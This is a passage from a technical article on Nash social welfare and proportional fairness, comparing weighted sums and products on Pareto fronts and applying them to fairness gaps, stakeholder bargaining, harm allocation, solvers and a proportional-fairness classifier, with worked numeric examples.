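None of the five solutions dominates another. But the three in the middle all lie below the straight line between the endpoints, so maximising any weighted sum gives an endpoint. More weight on the first objective gives (5.5, 2), more weight on the second gives (2, 5.5), and equal weights give a tie between the two. Maximising the product gives (3.25, 3.5), one of the three middle solutions.

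*Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization* (2026) finds the same pattern on a smooth front that bends inwards. The weighted sum jumps from one end of the front to the other as its weights change, while other formulas reach points in between.

This advantage depends on the decision-maker being unable or unwilling to randomise. Tossing a coin between the two endpoints would give expected values of (3.75, 3.75), better on both objectives than (3.25, 3.5). With lotteries available, the middle point is no longer Pareto-optimal, and maximising the product would also select the coin toss. More generally, *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* gives a theorem that if the set is convex, each Pareto-optimal point is optimal for some weighted sum, though some of the weights may have to be zero. The product's ability to reach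 unsupported points therefore matters most when someone needs a single deterministic policy, such as one classifier with fixed thresholds.

### What a weighted product can still miss

Changing the weights of a product selects other points on the front. In the five-point example, weighted products select only the three points that weighted sums miss: (2.25, 4.5) if the first objective has less than about 24 per cent of the total weight, (4.25, 2.5) if it has more than about 65 per cent, and (3.25, 3.5) in between.

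If some outcome gives every player a positive gain, maximising a product with positive weights never selects an outcome that leaves a player at its reference point. It therefore misses the endpoints of the available part of the Pareto front, where one player has a gain of zero. The program also excludes Pareto-optimal outcomes that put a player below its reference point, so moving that point changes which part of the front is available.

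A weighted product also misses some Pareto-optimal points where everyone gains. Maximising it is equivalent to maximising a weighted sum of logarithms, as Nakada and Nakamura note in *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions* (2025), so it misses the points that a weighted sum would miss on a front plotted with logarithmic axes. For example, none of the gains (1, 9), (2, 2) and (9, 1) dominates another, but a weighted product never selects (2, 2). With equal weights the products are 9, 4 and 9, and shifting weight towards either player only favours that player's best option. Alpha fairness with an alpha of 2 selects (2, 2), as does maximising the smaller gain. According to *Trade-off invariance for weighted scalarizations in multi-objective optimization* (2026), a weighted version of maximising the smaller gain can reach the whole front even when it is not convex, but can also select points that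 are only weakly Pareto-optimal.

Maximising a weighted product can reach every supported point at which all players gain. If gains *g*ᵢ maximise a weighted sum with weights *w*ᵢ, they also maximise the weighted product with exponents *w*ᵢ*g*ᵢ. For any other outcome with gains *h*ᵢ, log(*h*ᵢ/*g*ᵢ) ≤ *h*ᵢ/*g*ᵢ − 1. Multiplying by the exponents and adding up shows that moving from *g* to *h* changes the logarithm of the weighted product by at most the sum of *w*ᵢ(*h*ᵢ − *g*ᵢ). This sum cannot be positive, because *g* maximises the weighted sum.

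On some non-convex sets, every Pareto-optimal outcome where everyone gains maximises some weighted product. Boche and Schubert (2009), in *Nash Bargaining and Proportional Fairness for Wireless Systems*, study signal quality in wireless networks whose users interfere with one another. The achievable combinations need not form a convex set, but under certain conditions they do once each value is replaced by its logarithm. If this logarithmic set is strictly convex, so that its boundary has no straight stretches, the product has at most one maximum. Whether the front in a fairness problem has this shape must be checked case by case.

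If people cannot agree on the weights, one could also keep every outcome unless another has a higher product under all the weights they consider reasonable. Nakada and Nakamura include rules of this kind in a family they derive from weaker versions of Nash's axioms. In the five-point example, if people think the first objective deserves between 20 and 70 per cent of the weight, all three middle points remain. This approach accommodates the disagreement, but someone must still choose among the remaining outcomes.

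### The weights implied by the product

When gains vary smoothly with the decision, one can see how the product trades them off near its maximum. A small change Δ*g*ᵢ in player *i*'s gain changes log *g*ᵢ by about Δ*g*ᵢ/*g*ᵢ. At the maximum, no feasible small change can make the total

Δ*g*₁/*g*₁ + … + Δ*g*ₙ/*g*ₙ

positive. This is the *first-order condition*. A weighted sum with weights of 1/*g*ᵢ has the same condition at that point, so the product acts locally as a weighted sum that gives each player a weight of 1 divided by its gain. At gains of (6, 3), the weights are 1/6 and 1/3.

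These weights depend on the solution, so nobody chooses them in advance. On a convex set, no outcome has a higher weighted sum under these weights than the Nash solution, but on other sets some outcomes may. In the five-point example, the gains at the Nash solution (3.25, 3.5) are 1.25 and 1.5, so the weights would be 0.8 and about 0.67. The weighted sum of gains is then 2 at this point, but 2.33 at one endpoint and 2.8 at the other. Maximising the weighted sum with these weights would therefore select an endpoint instead of the compromise.

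### A minimum share for every player

On a convex set, the first-order condition leads to a guarantee. Let *g* be the gains at the Nash solution, all of them positive, and let *h* be the gains of any other outcome that leaves nobody below their reference point. Convexity makes it possible to move a small fraction *t* of the way towards *h*, which changes each gain to *g*ᵢ + *t* × (*h*ᵢ − *g*ᵢ). The sum of logarithms then begins to change at the rate

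(*h*₁ − *g*₁)/*g*₁ + … + (*h*ₙ − *g*ₙ)/*g*ₙ = *h*₁/*g*₁ + … + *h*ₙ/*g*ₙ − *n*

This rate cannot be positive at a maximum, so the *n* ratios add up to at most *n*, and their average is at most 1. This is the proportional fairness condition, written with ratios instead of percentage changes.

Let *h* be the outcome that is best for player *i*. The other players' ratios are at least zero, so *h*ᵢ/*g*ᵢ is at most *n*. Each of the *n* players therefore gets at least 1/*n* of its largest possible gain. Alice values all the sweets at 230 and Bob values them at 22, so they are guaranteed at least 115 and 11 respectively. Maximising the product gives them 200 and 20, whereas maximising the sum gives Bob nothing.

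The same inequality protects groups of players. No other outcome can multiply the gains of 3 players out of 10 by more than 10/3 each, because their three ratios alone would then add up to more than 10. Ebadian and colleagues also show that no player can more than double its gain by switching to an outcome that harms only one other player. The remaining *n* − 2 ratios would be at least 1, so with one ratio above 2 the total would exceed *n*.

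None of these results holds in general without convexity. In the five-point example, each player's largest gain is 3.5, but maximising the product gives them only 1.25 and 1.5, both less than half of that. A coin toss between the endpoints would give each exactly 1.75 on average. *Price of Fairness for Allocating a Bounded Resource* (2015) shows that on a general set there may be no outcome that keeps the average ratio at or below 1 against every alternative. If there is one, it maximises the product, and any other such outcome gives each player the same gain as it does.

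The guarantee also limits the weights implied by the product. If we measure each player's gain as a fraction of its largest possible gain, the Nash solution gives every player between 1/*n* and 1. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* uses this to show that the corresponding weights, suitably scaled, also lie between 1/*n* and 1, so with two players, neither can have more than twice the weight of the other.

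The average ratio can be used to check how good an outcome is without knowing the maximum. Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues (2022), in *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting*, measure an outcome's shortfall by the largest average ratio that any alternative achieves. If this is 1.1, no alternative has a geometric mean more than 10 per cent higher, because the geometric mean of the ratios never exceeds their average. This check does not need convexity.

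When the players are groups, randomising between policies averages each group's expected welfare, so the set of expected gains is convex. When they are fairness measures, randomising can do better than the average. If a selector randomises between two decision rules, each group's selection rate is the average of its rates under the two rules, so the demographic-parity gap is at most the average of the two gaps, and smaller if the rules favour different groups. The same is true of the equal-opportunity gap, because the number of qualified people in each group is fixed. This is enough for the guarantee, which Ebadian, Freeman and Shah prove for any closed and bounded set where, for every blend of outcomes, some feasible outcome is at least as good for everyone. In the 70-place example, choosing at random between 42 and 43 places for A reduces both gaps from 0.30 to 0.15, exactly half of the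 largest possible reduction.

Predictive parity, which compares the share of selected people who are qualified, however, can fail when a selector randomises between two rules that each satisfy it. Suppose one rule selects 10 per cent of A and 30 per cent of B, and 90 per cent of those selected from each group are qualified. Another selects 50 per cent of A and 10 per cent of B, and half of those selected from each group are qualified. Both rules satisfy predictive parity. If the selector tosses a coin for each applicant to choose between them, about 57 per cent of those selected from A will be qualified but 80 per cent of those from B. With predictive parity as a player, randomising may therefore fail to provide the blends that the guarantee requires, and the player could get less than its 1/*n* share.

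## Choosing the players, their gains and the reference point

Anyone maximising Nash social welfare has to decide who or what the players are, what counts as a gain for each, and the level from which to count it. The program that Charkhgard and colleagues describe fits any optimisation problem because it leaves these decisions to the user. In the 70-place example, these decisions alone can move the answer from one end of the Pareto front to the other. The figures in the table are for a selector who takes qualified people first, with the groups' gains counted from zero.

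| Players | What counts as a gain | Places for A | Places for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups A and B | Every place | 35 | 35 |
| Groups A and B | Every place, at half value if it goes to an unqualified person | 45 | 25 |
| Groups A and B | Every place that goes to a qualified person | 50 | 20 |
| Demographic parity and equal opportunity | The reduction of each gap below 0.30 | 42 or 43 | 28 or 27 |

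### Groups as players

*Maximin Relative Improvement* (Han, Banerjee and Sun, 2026) treats choosing a single prediction model for several groups as a bargaining problem between the groups. A group's gain is the model's reduction in average error on its members relative to a simple baseline. *Fairness-Aware Meta-Learning via Nash Bargaining* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) also makes demographic subgroups the players, but they bargain over adjustments to a model during training.

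Accuracy can be a poor measure of how much a group benefits from a decision. If the selector in the example rejected everyone in B, its decisions about B would still be 80 per cent accurate, because 80 of B's 100 applicants are unqualified. Giving B 35 places, with qualified people first, would raise accuracy only to 85 per cent. Accuracy is a much better measure of benefit in medical diagnosis, where patients want the right answer whatever it is.

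*Fairness vs Performance* suggests assigning a value to each of four cases, according to whether the person is selected and whether they are qualified. The selection rate gives every selected person a benefit of 1 and everyone else 0. That would be wrong for a treatment that helps people with a disease and harms everyone else through side effects. The first three rows of the table differ only in the value of a place to an unqualified person, which is 1, then a half, then 0. That value determines whether the groups end up with equal selection rates or every qualified applicant gets in.

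The individual applicants could also be the players, with each applicant's gain measured as their chance of a place. With 70 places for 200 people and no rule about qualifications, the product of their chances is largest when all the chances are equal. The selector would then draw lots, giving everyone a 35 per cent chance.

### Fairness measures as players

When the players are demographic parity and equal opportunity, each player's gain is the reduction in a gap between groups. Han and colleagues note that their framework can also use evaluation metrics as players instead of groups. Using metrics is convenient if a law or company policy already names them. But a smaller gap is not a benefit to anyone in particular, and the numbers don't show whether it shrank because one group did better or because another did worse.

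The choice of measures also affects how much weight each objective gets. Suppose the selector adds a third player, the number of qualified people chosen, and measures its gain from the 55 chosen under the equal split. Along the front, each place moved from B to A raises this number by one and narrows the equal-opportunity gap by 0.02. The two gains are therefore always in proportion, so adding the new player has the same effect as squaring the equal-opportunity factor. The product is now largest when A gets 45 places, rather than 42 or 43. Equal opportunity gets double weight, though nobody chose this, because two of the measures track the same thing.

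Overlap of this kind also occurs in real data. *Accuracy and Fairness Trade-offs in Machine Learning* (2020) used the COMPAS data on reoffending to study three objectives: prediction error, unequal selection rates and unequal false-negative rates. At high accuracy, the two fairness measures moved together, and both got worse as accuracy rose. They traded off slightly against each other only at medium accuracy. If all three objectives were players, the Nash product would mostly weigh two versions of the same concern against accuracy. It makes sense to check for such overlaps before giving each measure its own factor.

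### Stakeholders as players

A third option is to treat the people and organisations with an interest in the policy as the players. Vineis, Perelli and Tolomei (2025) tried this in *Beyond Predictions*, using data from Lending Club, an American lending platform. Their players are a bank, an applicant and a regulator. For each application, the system can grant the loan, grant a smaller one or refuse, and the borrower may then repay in full, in part or not at all. Each player has a score between 0 and 1 for each of the nine combinations of decision and repayment.

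A prediction model estimates how likely each kind of repayment is. Weighting the players' scores by these probabilities gives each player an expected score for each action. Nash bargaining then selects the action with the largest product of the players' gains over their fallback scores. Vineis and colleagues compared this with several other compromise rules, rules that serve a single player and rules based on prediction alone. The prediction-only rules tended to do well on accuracy but worse on demographic parity.

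Vineis and colleagues wrote the scores themselves, based on what banks, applicants and regulators typically want, and added some random noise. When they made the players more self-interested, the trade-off between performance and fairness became sharper, so the results depend a good deal on the scores. In the strictest version, the bank values a loan only if it expects full repayment, and the applicant values approval whatever the chance of repaying.

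Demographic parity cannot be a factor in this product, because the players bargain over one application at a time and parity is a property of all the decisions together. The user considers it afterwards, when ranking the compromise rules by a weighted sum of fairness, accuracy and other metrics. This ranking needs weights, which Nash social welfare was supposed to make unnecessary.

Each stakeholder can care about several objectives. *Fairness-Aware Performance Evaluation for Multi-Party Multi-Objective Optimization* gives the example of drone routes, where regulators emphasise safety and compliance while operators want low costs and flexibility. It gives each decision-maker one factor in the product, however many objectives they have. If every objective were a player instead, a regulator with three fairness measures would have three factors, while a company with one objective would have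 only one. Making the regulator a single player avoids this, but someone then has to combine the three measures into one score.

### The zero matters more than the unit

Changing the unit of a player's gain does not change the Nash solution, as the three-option example showed. *Fair Selection of Generalized Nash Equilibria* (2026) finds the same for two agents with identical costs who share one unit of charge. Tripling one agent's costs changes both the split that maximises total welfare and the split that is best for the worst-off agent, but the Nash solution still gives each agent half.

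A product of gains selects the same model whether each group's gain is measured in raw units or as a fraction of its largest possible gain. This is useful when groups differ in how much they can gain from a model. Han and colleagues predicted incomes from the 2018 American Community Survey in 400 combinations of state, grouping and predictor. The ratio between the two groups' largest possible gains ranged from 0.04 to 3.48, and was between 0.8 and 1.25 in only 27 per cent of cases. For North Dakota, with age as the predictor, non-white workers had about ten times as much to gain as white workers.

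The point from which gains are counted does affect the solution. In the 70-place example, the two gaps sum to 0.30 everywhere on the front, so for any given reference gaps the total gain is fixed, and the product is largest when the two gains are equal. The selected demographic-parity gap is then

(0.30 + reference gap for demographic parity − reference gap for equal opportunity) / 2

as long as this lies between 0 and 0.30. Reference gaps of (0.30, 0.30), with demographic parity first, select gaps of (0.15, 0.15). Reference gaps of (0.50, 0.30) select (0.25, 0.05). To reach these values exactly, the selector has to toss a coin between 42 and 43 places for A, or between 47 and 48. Raising a reference gap by 0.20 therefore raises the selected gap by 0.10, since a measure that starts from a worse position has already gained more at every point on the front.

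### The status quo

Reference gaps of (0.50, 0.30) could come from an existing selector. Suppose it gives A 60 places, 40 of them to qualified applicants, and gives B 10 places, all to qualified applicants. The selection rates are 0.60 and 0.10, and the rates among the qualified are 0.80 and 0.50. Measuring gains from the current gaps is practical because anyone can observe them. It also ensures that neither gap gets worse than it is today, since the program excludes outcomes that leave a player below its reference point.

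But a bad record on one measure makes the target for that measure more lenient. A company that expected this and found demographic parity inconvenient could let its selection rates for different groups drift apart before anyone measured them.

When the players are groups, using the status quo as the reference point also preserves past disadvantages. Suppose there used to be 60 places, 50 for A and 10 for B, and there are now 70. If each group's gain is the number of places above its old allocation, the product is largest when they share the ten new places equally, which leaves A with 55 and B with 15. If gains are counted from zero, each group gets 35. The status quo may be the right reference point if the groups really could refuse a new division and keep the places they have. It is much harder to defend if B had only 10 places because of discrimination.

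If the status quo is already Pareto-optimal, the players have nothing to bargain over. For example, if the current selector gives A 50 places and B 20, the demographic-parity gap is 0.30 and the equal-opportunity gap is 0. Under the qualified-first rule, every other split would widen the equal-opportunity gap, so the program returns the current policy, however large its demographic-parity gap.

### The nadir point

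The *nadir point* consists of the worst value that each objective takes on the Pareto front. In the example it is (0.30, 0.30), because the front runs from (0.30, 0) to (0, 0.30). Every Pareto-optimal outcome is at least as good as the nadir point on every objective, so using it as the reference point doesn't exclude any of them. Because the nadir point depends only on the Pareto front, an unusually bad existing policy doesn't influence the result.

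The nadir point consists of the worst value of each objective on the Pareto front. With two objectives, the two ends of the front are enough to find it. With three or more, an objective may take its worst value at a point where none of the others is at its best, so finding the nadir point can require searching the whole front.

The nadir point also depends on which options are available. Suppose a new regulation caps A's places at 45. The splits with 42 and 43 places for A are still allowed, but the worst demographic-parity gap on the front is now 0.20. When gains are measured from (0.20, 0.30), the product is largest when A gets 40 places. The regulation removed only options that the selector would not have chosen, yet the choice changed. Nash's independence axiom rules this out if the reference point is fixed, but not if someone recalculates it from the remaining options.

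### A baseline model

When the players are groups, Han and colleagues measure gains relative to a predictor that uses almost no information about individuals. In regression it predicts the average outcome, and in classification it can predict the most common class. This baseline is easy to reproduce and doesn't depend on anyone's past policy.

They also prove that filling in the set of achievable group losses to make it convex adds no new Pareto-optimal points if the loss is a convex and continuous function of the model's parameters, the set of allowed parameters is convex, closed and bounded, and a mild technical condition holds. Bargaining solutions that assume a convex set then correspond to a single model, without randomising between models. Gaps in yes-or-no decisions generally don't meet these conditions, so the result does not carry over when the players are fairness measures.

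An uninformative baseline is also useless for fairness measures, because drawing lots for the 70 places already brings both expected gaps to zero, and no policy can improve on that. The most accurate selector is no better as a baseline in this example, because its equal-opportunity gap is also zero. Real models make mistakes and usually have some gap on both measures, so the best unconstrained model may be a workable baseline in practice.

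### Levelling down

So far the selector has taken qualified people first. Without that rule, it can bring both gaps to zero by levelling down, selecting 35 qualified people from A, and 14 qualified and 21 unqualified people from B. If gains are counted from (0.30, 0.30), their product is 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09, compared with 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225 for the earlier compromise. On the two gaps, the new selection dominates the whole old front.

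The selection with no gaps is also worse at finding qualified people. Its accuracy (the share of the 200 applicants whom the selector classifies correctly) is 79 per cent, compared with an average of 92.5 per cent for the compromise.

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that levelling down results from measuring fairness only by differences between groups. A method can close a gap by improving results for the disadvantaged group or by worsening them for the advantaged one, and either change improves the measured fairness. Mittelstadt and colleagues object in particular to losses for one group that don't help another. For instance, equalising detection rates in cancer screening could mean missing more cancers in the group with the better rate.

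The obvious remedy is to make accuracy a third player, but the result then depends on the level from which its gain is counted.

| Accuracy counted from | Product for the selection with no gaps | Product for the compromise |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.0261 | 0.0096 |
| 65% | 0.0126 | 0.0062 |
| 75% | 0.0036 | 0.0039 |

The compromise has the larger product only if the reference level is above 74.5 per cent. Two natural baselines are well below that. Drawing lots would be 54.5 per cent accurate on average, and rejecting everyone would be 65 per cent accurate, because 130 of the 200 applicants are unqualified. Someone could choose either in good faith and end up with the selection that levels down.

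Even a reference level of 75 per cent doesn't rule out levelling down, because a third selection has a larger product than both of these. It takes 40 qualified people from A, and 16 qualified and 14 unqualified people from B. The gaps are (0.10, 0), accuracy is 86 per cent, and the product is 0.0066. Four of B's qualified applicants still lose their places to unqualified ones, with no benefit to A.

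Mittelstadt and colleagues propose *minimum rate constraints*, which set a floor under each group's results. If at least 80 per cent of the qualified people in each group must get a place, the selection with no gaps is no longer allowed, since it admits only 70 per cent. Among the remaining selections, the largest product of gap reductions again comes from the one with 40 qualified people from A and 16 from B. The floor helps five qualified people in A and two in B, but it doesn't protect B's other four. Once both groups reach the floor, the product of gap reductions still doesn't penalise levelling down.

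The selection with no gaps is Pareto-optimal if the objectives are the two gaps. It remains so if accuracy is added as a third objective, because no other selection with both gaps at zero is more accurate. But if the objectives are the shares of qualified people in each group who get a place, the equal split dominates it, with 70 per cent in A and 100 per cent in B instead of 70 per cent in each. The equal split also has the higher product of shares, 0.70 against 0.49. Whether an outcome is Pareto-optimal therefore depends on which objectives are listed, and maximising their product does not protect anything left off the list.

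### Why harms need different treatment

Many decisions distribute burdens, such as wrongful rejections or false accusations. Minimising the product of these harms fails in the same way as it did for fairness gaps. Suppose one policy causes harms of 1 and 9 to two groups, and another causes a harm of 4 to each. The products are 9 and 16, so minimising would select the first policy, although its harms are larger in total and much less equal.

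A product responds to percentage changes in its factors. When the factors are gains, this favours players who have little, because a small addition is a large percentage of what they have. When the factors are harms, it instead favours players who already suffer little, because a small reduction is a large percentage of their harm.

Cookson and colleagues study public decisions that impose costs, such as where to put a landfill or which neighbourhoods lose power during a shortage. They allow lotteries between the alternatives and first adapt proportional fairness to costs. A lottery is proportionally fair if, for every move to another lottery, the percentage changes in people's costs add up to zero or more. For gains, the total must instead be zero or less, and a lottery that meets that condition maximises the product of people's gains. The condition for costs corresponds to critical points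 of the product of people's costs, which need not be maxima or minima.

Several allocations can be proportionally fair. If two people have to do one chore, splitting it equally is proportionally fair, but so is giving all of it to either person. Requiring everyone to bear some of the burden leaves only the equal split. More generally, when people divide chores, the proportionally fair allocations that meet this requirement are the ones a market would produce if everyone had to take on chores of equal total value.

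When public decisions impose harms, proportional fairness can favour the option that harms more people. Suppose a landfill at one site would harm two people and at another would harm one, with each person's harm equal to 1. The only proportionally fair lottery in which everyone has some chance of being harmed chooses the site that harms two people with probability 2/3. If that site would harm *k* people, the probability is *k*/(*k* + 1), which rises with *k*.

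Cookson and colleagues therefore propose a rule that converts costs into gains and maximises the product of the gains. A person's gain is their cost under their worst alternative minus their actual cost. In the landfill example, the rule assigns probability 1/3 to the site that harms two people. With *n* people, it guarantees each an expected cost no higher than if their best alternative were chosen with probability 1/*n* and their worst otherwise. For three people whose costs run from 0 to 1, this limit is 2/3, which is the expected cost to the person near the other site.

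The rule is less good at dividing chores, where it can miss a stronger guarantee that other methods provide. It also depends on the worst available alternative, even if nobody would choose it. Cookson and colleagues show that this kind of dependence is hard to avoid, because no rule can simultaneously treat people symmetrically in the simplest cases, satisfy a condition similar to Nash's independence axiom, and always provide the guarantee described above.

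Fairness gaps can be converted in the same way. Under the qualified-first rule, the worst possible gaps are 0.70 and 1, which occur when one group gets all the places. Measuring gains from these values selects the equal split, with gaps of (0, 0.30). Both measures improve by 0.70, but equal opportunity is at its worst value on the front. The nadir point seems a more sensible reference when nobody is considering dominated options, such as giving every place to one group, because it ignores them.

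### Negotiating the terms

The parties could negotiate instead of having a designer decide what each of them wants. *Bargaining Over Bias*, a 2026 simulation study, notes that system designers almost always set fairness requirements alone. It defines a contract with three terms: a fairness threshold, a weight for harms and an accuracy budget. Twenty simulated stakeholders negotiated these terms for 150 rounds under four protocols, which included Nash bargaining, unanimity and a hybrid that first uses the median to narrow the scope of the negotiation and then applies Nash bargaining.

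The hybrid scored 4.06 for social welfare, the sum of the stakeholders' satisfaction with the contract, against 2.54 for Nash bargaining alone. It reached agreement in every round, while the unanimity protocol never did. Nash bargaining aims to maximise the product, so it can work as intended and still score lower on the sum. The sum can also rise while stakeholders whose views are far from the median get a worse deal.

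A simulation like this can show what follows from the preferences its designers assumed, for example that a protocol tends to stall when twenty parties disagree. It cannot show that real stakeholders have such preferences or would accept the resulting contract. According to the study, the negotiators' satisfaction is also distinct from what happens to demographic groups afterwards, so the scores are no evidence that any protocol reduces disparities.

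*FairPlay* is a web application in which several users negotiate how to remove bias from a dataset, without first agreeing on a theory of fairness. In user studies, participants reached a consensus within about five rounds. This suggests that people with different ideas of fairness can reach an agreement, although a lender and the applicants it rejects may find it harder than volunteers in a study.

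## Maximising the product directly

Once the players, their gains and the reference point are fixed, finding the Nash solution is an optimisation problem. If the decisions can vary continuously, as selection probabilities can, standard software usually finds the exact maximum. Yes-or-no decisions make the maximum harder to find, and with a neural network there is generally no guarantee of finding it.

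### Logarithms and convex solvers

The product of the gains is an awkward objective because it is not concave. A function is *concave* if its value at any weighted average of two points is at least the same weighted average of its values at those points. Gains of (0, 0) and (2, 2) have products of 0 and 4, but their midpoint, (1, 1), has a product of only 1, which is less than the average of 2. The sum of logarithms is concave wherever all gains are positive. On a convex set, every local maximum of a concave function is also a global one, so a solver that improves its answer in small steps cannot get stuck at a lower peak.

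This works if the set of allowed decisions is convex and each gain is a concave function of the decisions, as linear gains are. *Exact Solution Approaches for Integer Linear Generalized Maximum Multiplicative Programs* (Ghasemi Saghand and Charkhgard, 2019) describes taking logarithms and using a convex solver as the typical method when gains and constraints are linear and no decision has to be a whole number. The running time is then polynomial in the size of the problem.

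Reductions in fairness gaps can also be concave gains. Suppose the decisions are the applicants' probabilities of selection. Each group's selection rate is a linear function of these probabilities, so the demographic-parity gap, the absolute difference between the rates of groups A and B, is convex. Subtracting it from a fixed reference gap gives a concave gain. Two linear constraints can replace the absolute value, requiring the gain to be at most the reference gap minus (A's rate − B's rate) and at most the reference gap minus (B's rate − A's rate). Equal opportunity works the same way, but predictive parity does not, because it divides by the number of people selected, which depends on the decisions.

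In the 70-place example with qualified people first, the only decision on the Pareto front is *a*, the number of places for A. Counted from gaps of 0.30, the objective is

log(1 − 0.02*a*) + log(0.02*a* − 0.70)

and a solver returns *a* = 42.5, the same coin toss between 42 and 43 places as before.

### Linear pieces and cones

Linear solvers are faster and more widely available than general convex ones, and a linear program can approximate the logarithm. The logarithmic curve lies on or below each of its tangents, so the program can replace log *g* with a new variable that must stay on or below several tangent lines. Maximising then raises the variable to the lowest of these lines. If the tangents touch the curve at points each at twice the gain of the one before, the variable exceeds the logarithm by at most 0.06, so the geometric mean of the solution is at least 94 per cent of the best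 possible. Spacing the points 10 per cent apart raises this to 99.9 per cent, but covering gains from 0.01 to 1 then takes about 50 tangents per player instead of 8.

The logarithm is undefined at zero, so the program needs a small positive floor on each gain. *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* (2026) sets such a floor in a mixed-integer linear program (a linear program in which some decisions must be whole numbers), where a central planner chooses the agreements for all the parties. If some player cannot gain under any outcome, a program with a floor has no solution. This is arguably better than having every outcome tie with a product of zero, because the designer learns about the problem.

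The *second-order-cone* form needs no approximation of the logarithm. It maximises a variable γ that must not exceed the geometric mean of the gains. For two players this means γ ≤ √(*g*₁*g*₂), which for non-negative gains is the same as

√(γ² + ((*g*₁ − *g*₂)/2)²) ≤ (*g*₁ + *g*₂)/2

The left side is the length of a vector and the right side is linear. Commercial solvers such as CPLEX, Gurobi and Xpress accept constraints of this kind.

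With more players, one pairs the gains, then pairs the results, and so on. If the number of players is not a power of two, one uses γ in place of the missing gains. For three players the constraints are *s* ≤ √(*g*₁*g*₂), *t* ≤ √(*g*₃γ) and γ ≤ √(*st*). Together they give γ⁴ ≤ *g*₁*g*₂*g*₃γ, so γ³ is at most the product of the three gains, as required.

Unequal weights are less convenient because this construction needs whole numbers. Weights of 0.51 and 0.49 become 51 copies of one gain and 49 of the other, and γ fills 28 more places to reach 128. For this reason, Ghasemi Saghand and Charkhgard designed algorithms that use the weights directly. They also report that, for continuous linear problems, the cone form is faster than giving the logarithms to a convex solver, and that methods that solve a series of linear programs can be faster still.

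### Yes-or-no decisions

A selector who has to give each applicant a definite answer cannot use probabilities. This hardly matters in the 70-place example, since a computer can try all 71 splits. But each additional yes-or-no decision doubles the number of combinations, so with many interlocking decisions, trying them all soon becomes impossible. Maximising Nash social welfare is NP-hard even for dividing indivisible goods, so no polynomial-time method can solve every case unless P = NP.

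Exact methods can still solve many instances by ruling out large parts of the search. Suppose an algorithm has found an outcome with gains of (6, 3). Any outcome with a larger product must satisfy

*g*₁/6 + *g*₂/3 > 2

because the average of the two ratios is at least their geometric mean, which must exceed 1. The algorithm can add this inequality as a constraint, called a *cut*, and continue searching. In the three-option example, (9, 1) and (4, 3.5) both score about 1.83, so the cut removes them and proves that (6, 3) is best. The same inequality between averages gives an upper bound. The largest sum of gains in the example is 10, so no product can exceed 5 × 5 = 25.

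Ghasemi Saghand and Charkhgard built three algorithms from such cuts and bounds, each of which solves a series of integer linear programs, and ran 57,600 experiments. Among the commercial cone solvers, Xpress was at least ten times as fast as the others on many instances. One of the new algorithms, running on CPLEX, was at least twice as fast as Xpress on many instances. When the multiplicative objective was rewritten in linear form, the solvers could not find even a feasible solution to the smallest instances within an hour, while the new algorithms solved the largest original instances in less than 900 seconds.

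For larger problems, *A Criterion Space Search Feasibility Pump Heuristic for Solving Maximum Multiplicative Programs* (Khanal and Charkhgard, 2023) presents a method that does not guarantee an exact maximum. The method first ignores the whole-number requirement and maximises the sum of the gains. It then alternates between rounding the solution and finding the nearest point that satisfies the other constraints. Once it has a valid outcome, it adds a cut and starts again. On 270 large, randomly generated instances, its results were about 1.5 per cent from optimal.

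For indivisible goods and players with unequal weights, *New Convex Programming Technique for Nash Social Welfare and Scheduling* (Feng, Hu and Li, 2026) gives an approximation algorithm proven to achieve at least about 69 per cent of the best possible weighted geometric mean (a factor of 1.445). An earlier algorithm reached the same factor using a linear program of exponential size, but the new one needs only a program of polynomial size.

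### The proportional-fairness classifier

In *Fair for All*, Krishnaswamy, Jiang and colleagues (2020) applied the logarithmic form to classification. They believed they were the first to study proportional fairness in this setting. They wanted a guarantee that did not depend on a list of protected groups, because data on race or gender may be missing or legally unusable, and a broad category can hide very different subgroups.

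Krishnaswamy and colleagues treat every person in the data as a player, whose gain is the probability of being classified correctly, measured from a baseline of zero. The decision-maker chooses a probability distribution over a set of available classifiers. The *proportional-fairness classifier* is the distribution that maximises the sum of the logarithms of everyone's gains. They assume that the set also contains the opposite of every classifier, which reverses all its answers, so everyone can have a positive gain.

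In one of their examples, job candidates have two measured traits. The first trait perfectly predicts the right job for one gender and the second does so for the other, but the classifier does not have access to gender. Using only the first trait classifies everyone of one gender correctly and half of the other. Choosing between the traits with equal probability gives each gender an expected accuracy of 75 per cent. Overall accuracy is 75 per cent either way, so the more equal treatment does not reduce it in this example.

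Usually there is a cost. Suppose there are 75 people in group A and 25 in group B. The first classifier is right about everyone in A and 5 people in B. The second is right about everyone in B and 45 people in A. Both are therefore right about 50 people, whose gain is 1 whatever happens. Another 30 people, all in A, depend on the first classifier, and 20 people in B depend on the second. If *p* is the probability of using the first classifier, the objective is

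30 × log *p* + 20 × log(1 − *p*)

which is largest at *p* = 0.6.

| Rule | Accuracy in A | Accuracy in B | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the first classifier | 100% | 20% | 80% |
| Always the second classifier | 60% | 100% | 70% |
| First with probability 0.6 | 84% | 52% | 76% |

If the players were instead the two groups, each with its average accuracy as its gain, the second row would have the largest product, at 0.60 compared with 0.44 for the third. As in the radio example, making individuals the players gives large groups more influence, but then nobody has to know who is in which group.

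### A guarantee for every subset

If some available classifier is right about everyone in a subset that makes up a fraction α of the data, the proportional-fairness classifier has an average accuracy of at least α on that subset. This holds for all such subsets at once, including ones nobody has thought of.

The proof uses the condition on ratios that holds at any Nash solution on a convex set. Let *u*ᵢ be person *i*'s probability of being classified correctly under the Nash solution, and let *n* be the number of people. If each person's probability under an alternative classifier is divided by *u*ᵢ, the resulting ratios add up to at most *n*. Each person the alternative classifies correctly contributes 1/*u*ᵢ, so if it classifies the whole subset correctly, the values of 1/*u*ᵢ in the subset add up to at most *n*. The subset contains α*n* people, so their average 1/*u*ᵢ is at most 1/α. Their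 average *u*ᵢ is therefore at least α, because the arithmetic mean is never below the harmonic mean.

In the worked case, the first classifier is right about 80 people, 50 with *u*ᵢ = 1 and 30 with *u*ᵢ = 0.6. The sum is 50 + 30/0.6 = 100, which is exactly the limit. These 80 people are guaranteed an average of at least 80 per cent, and their actual average is 85 per cent.

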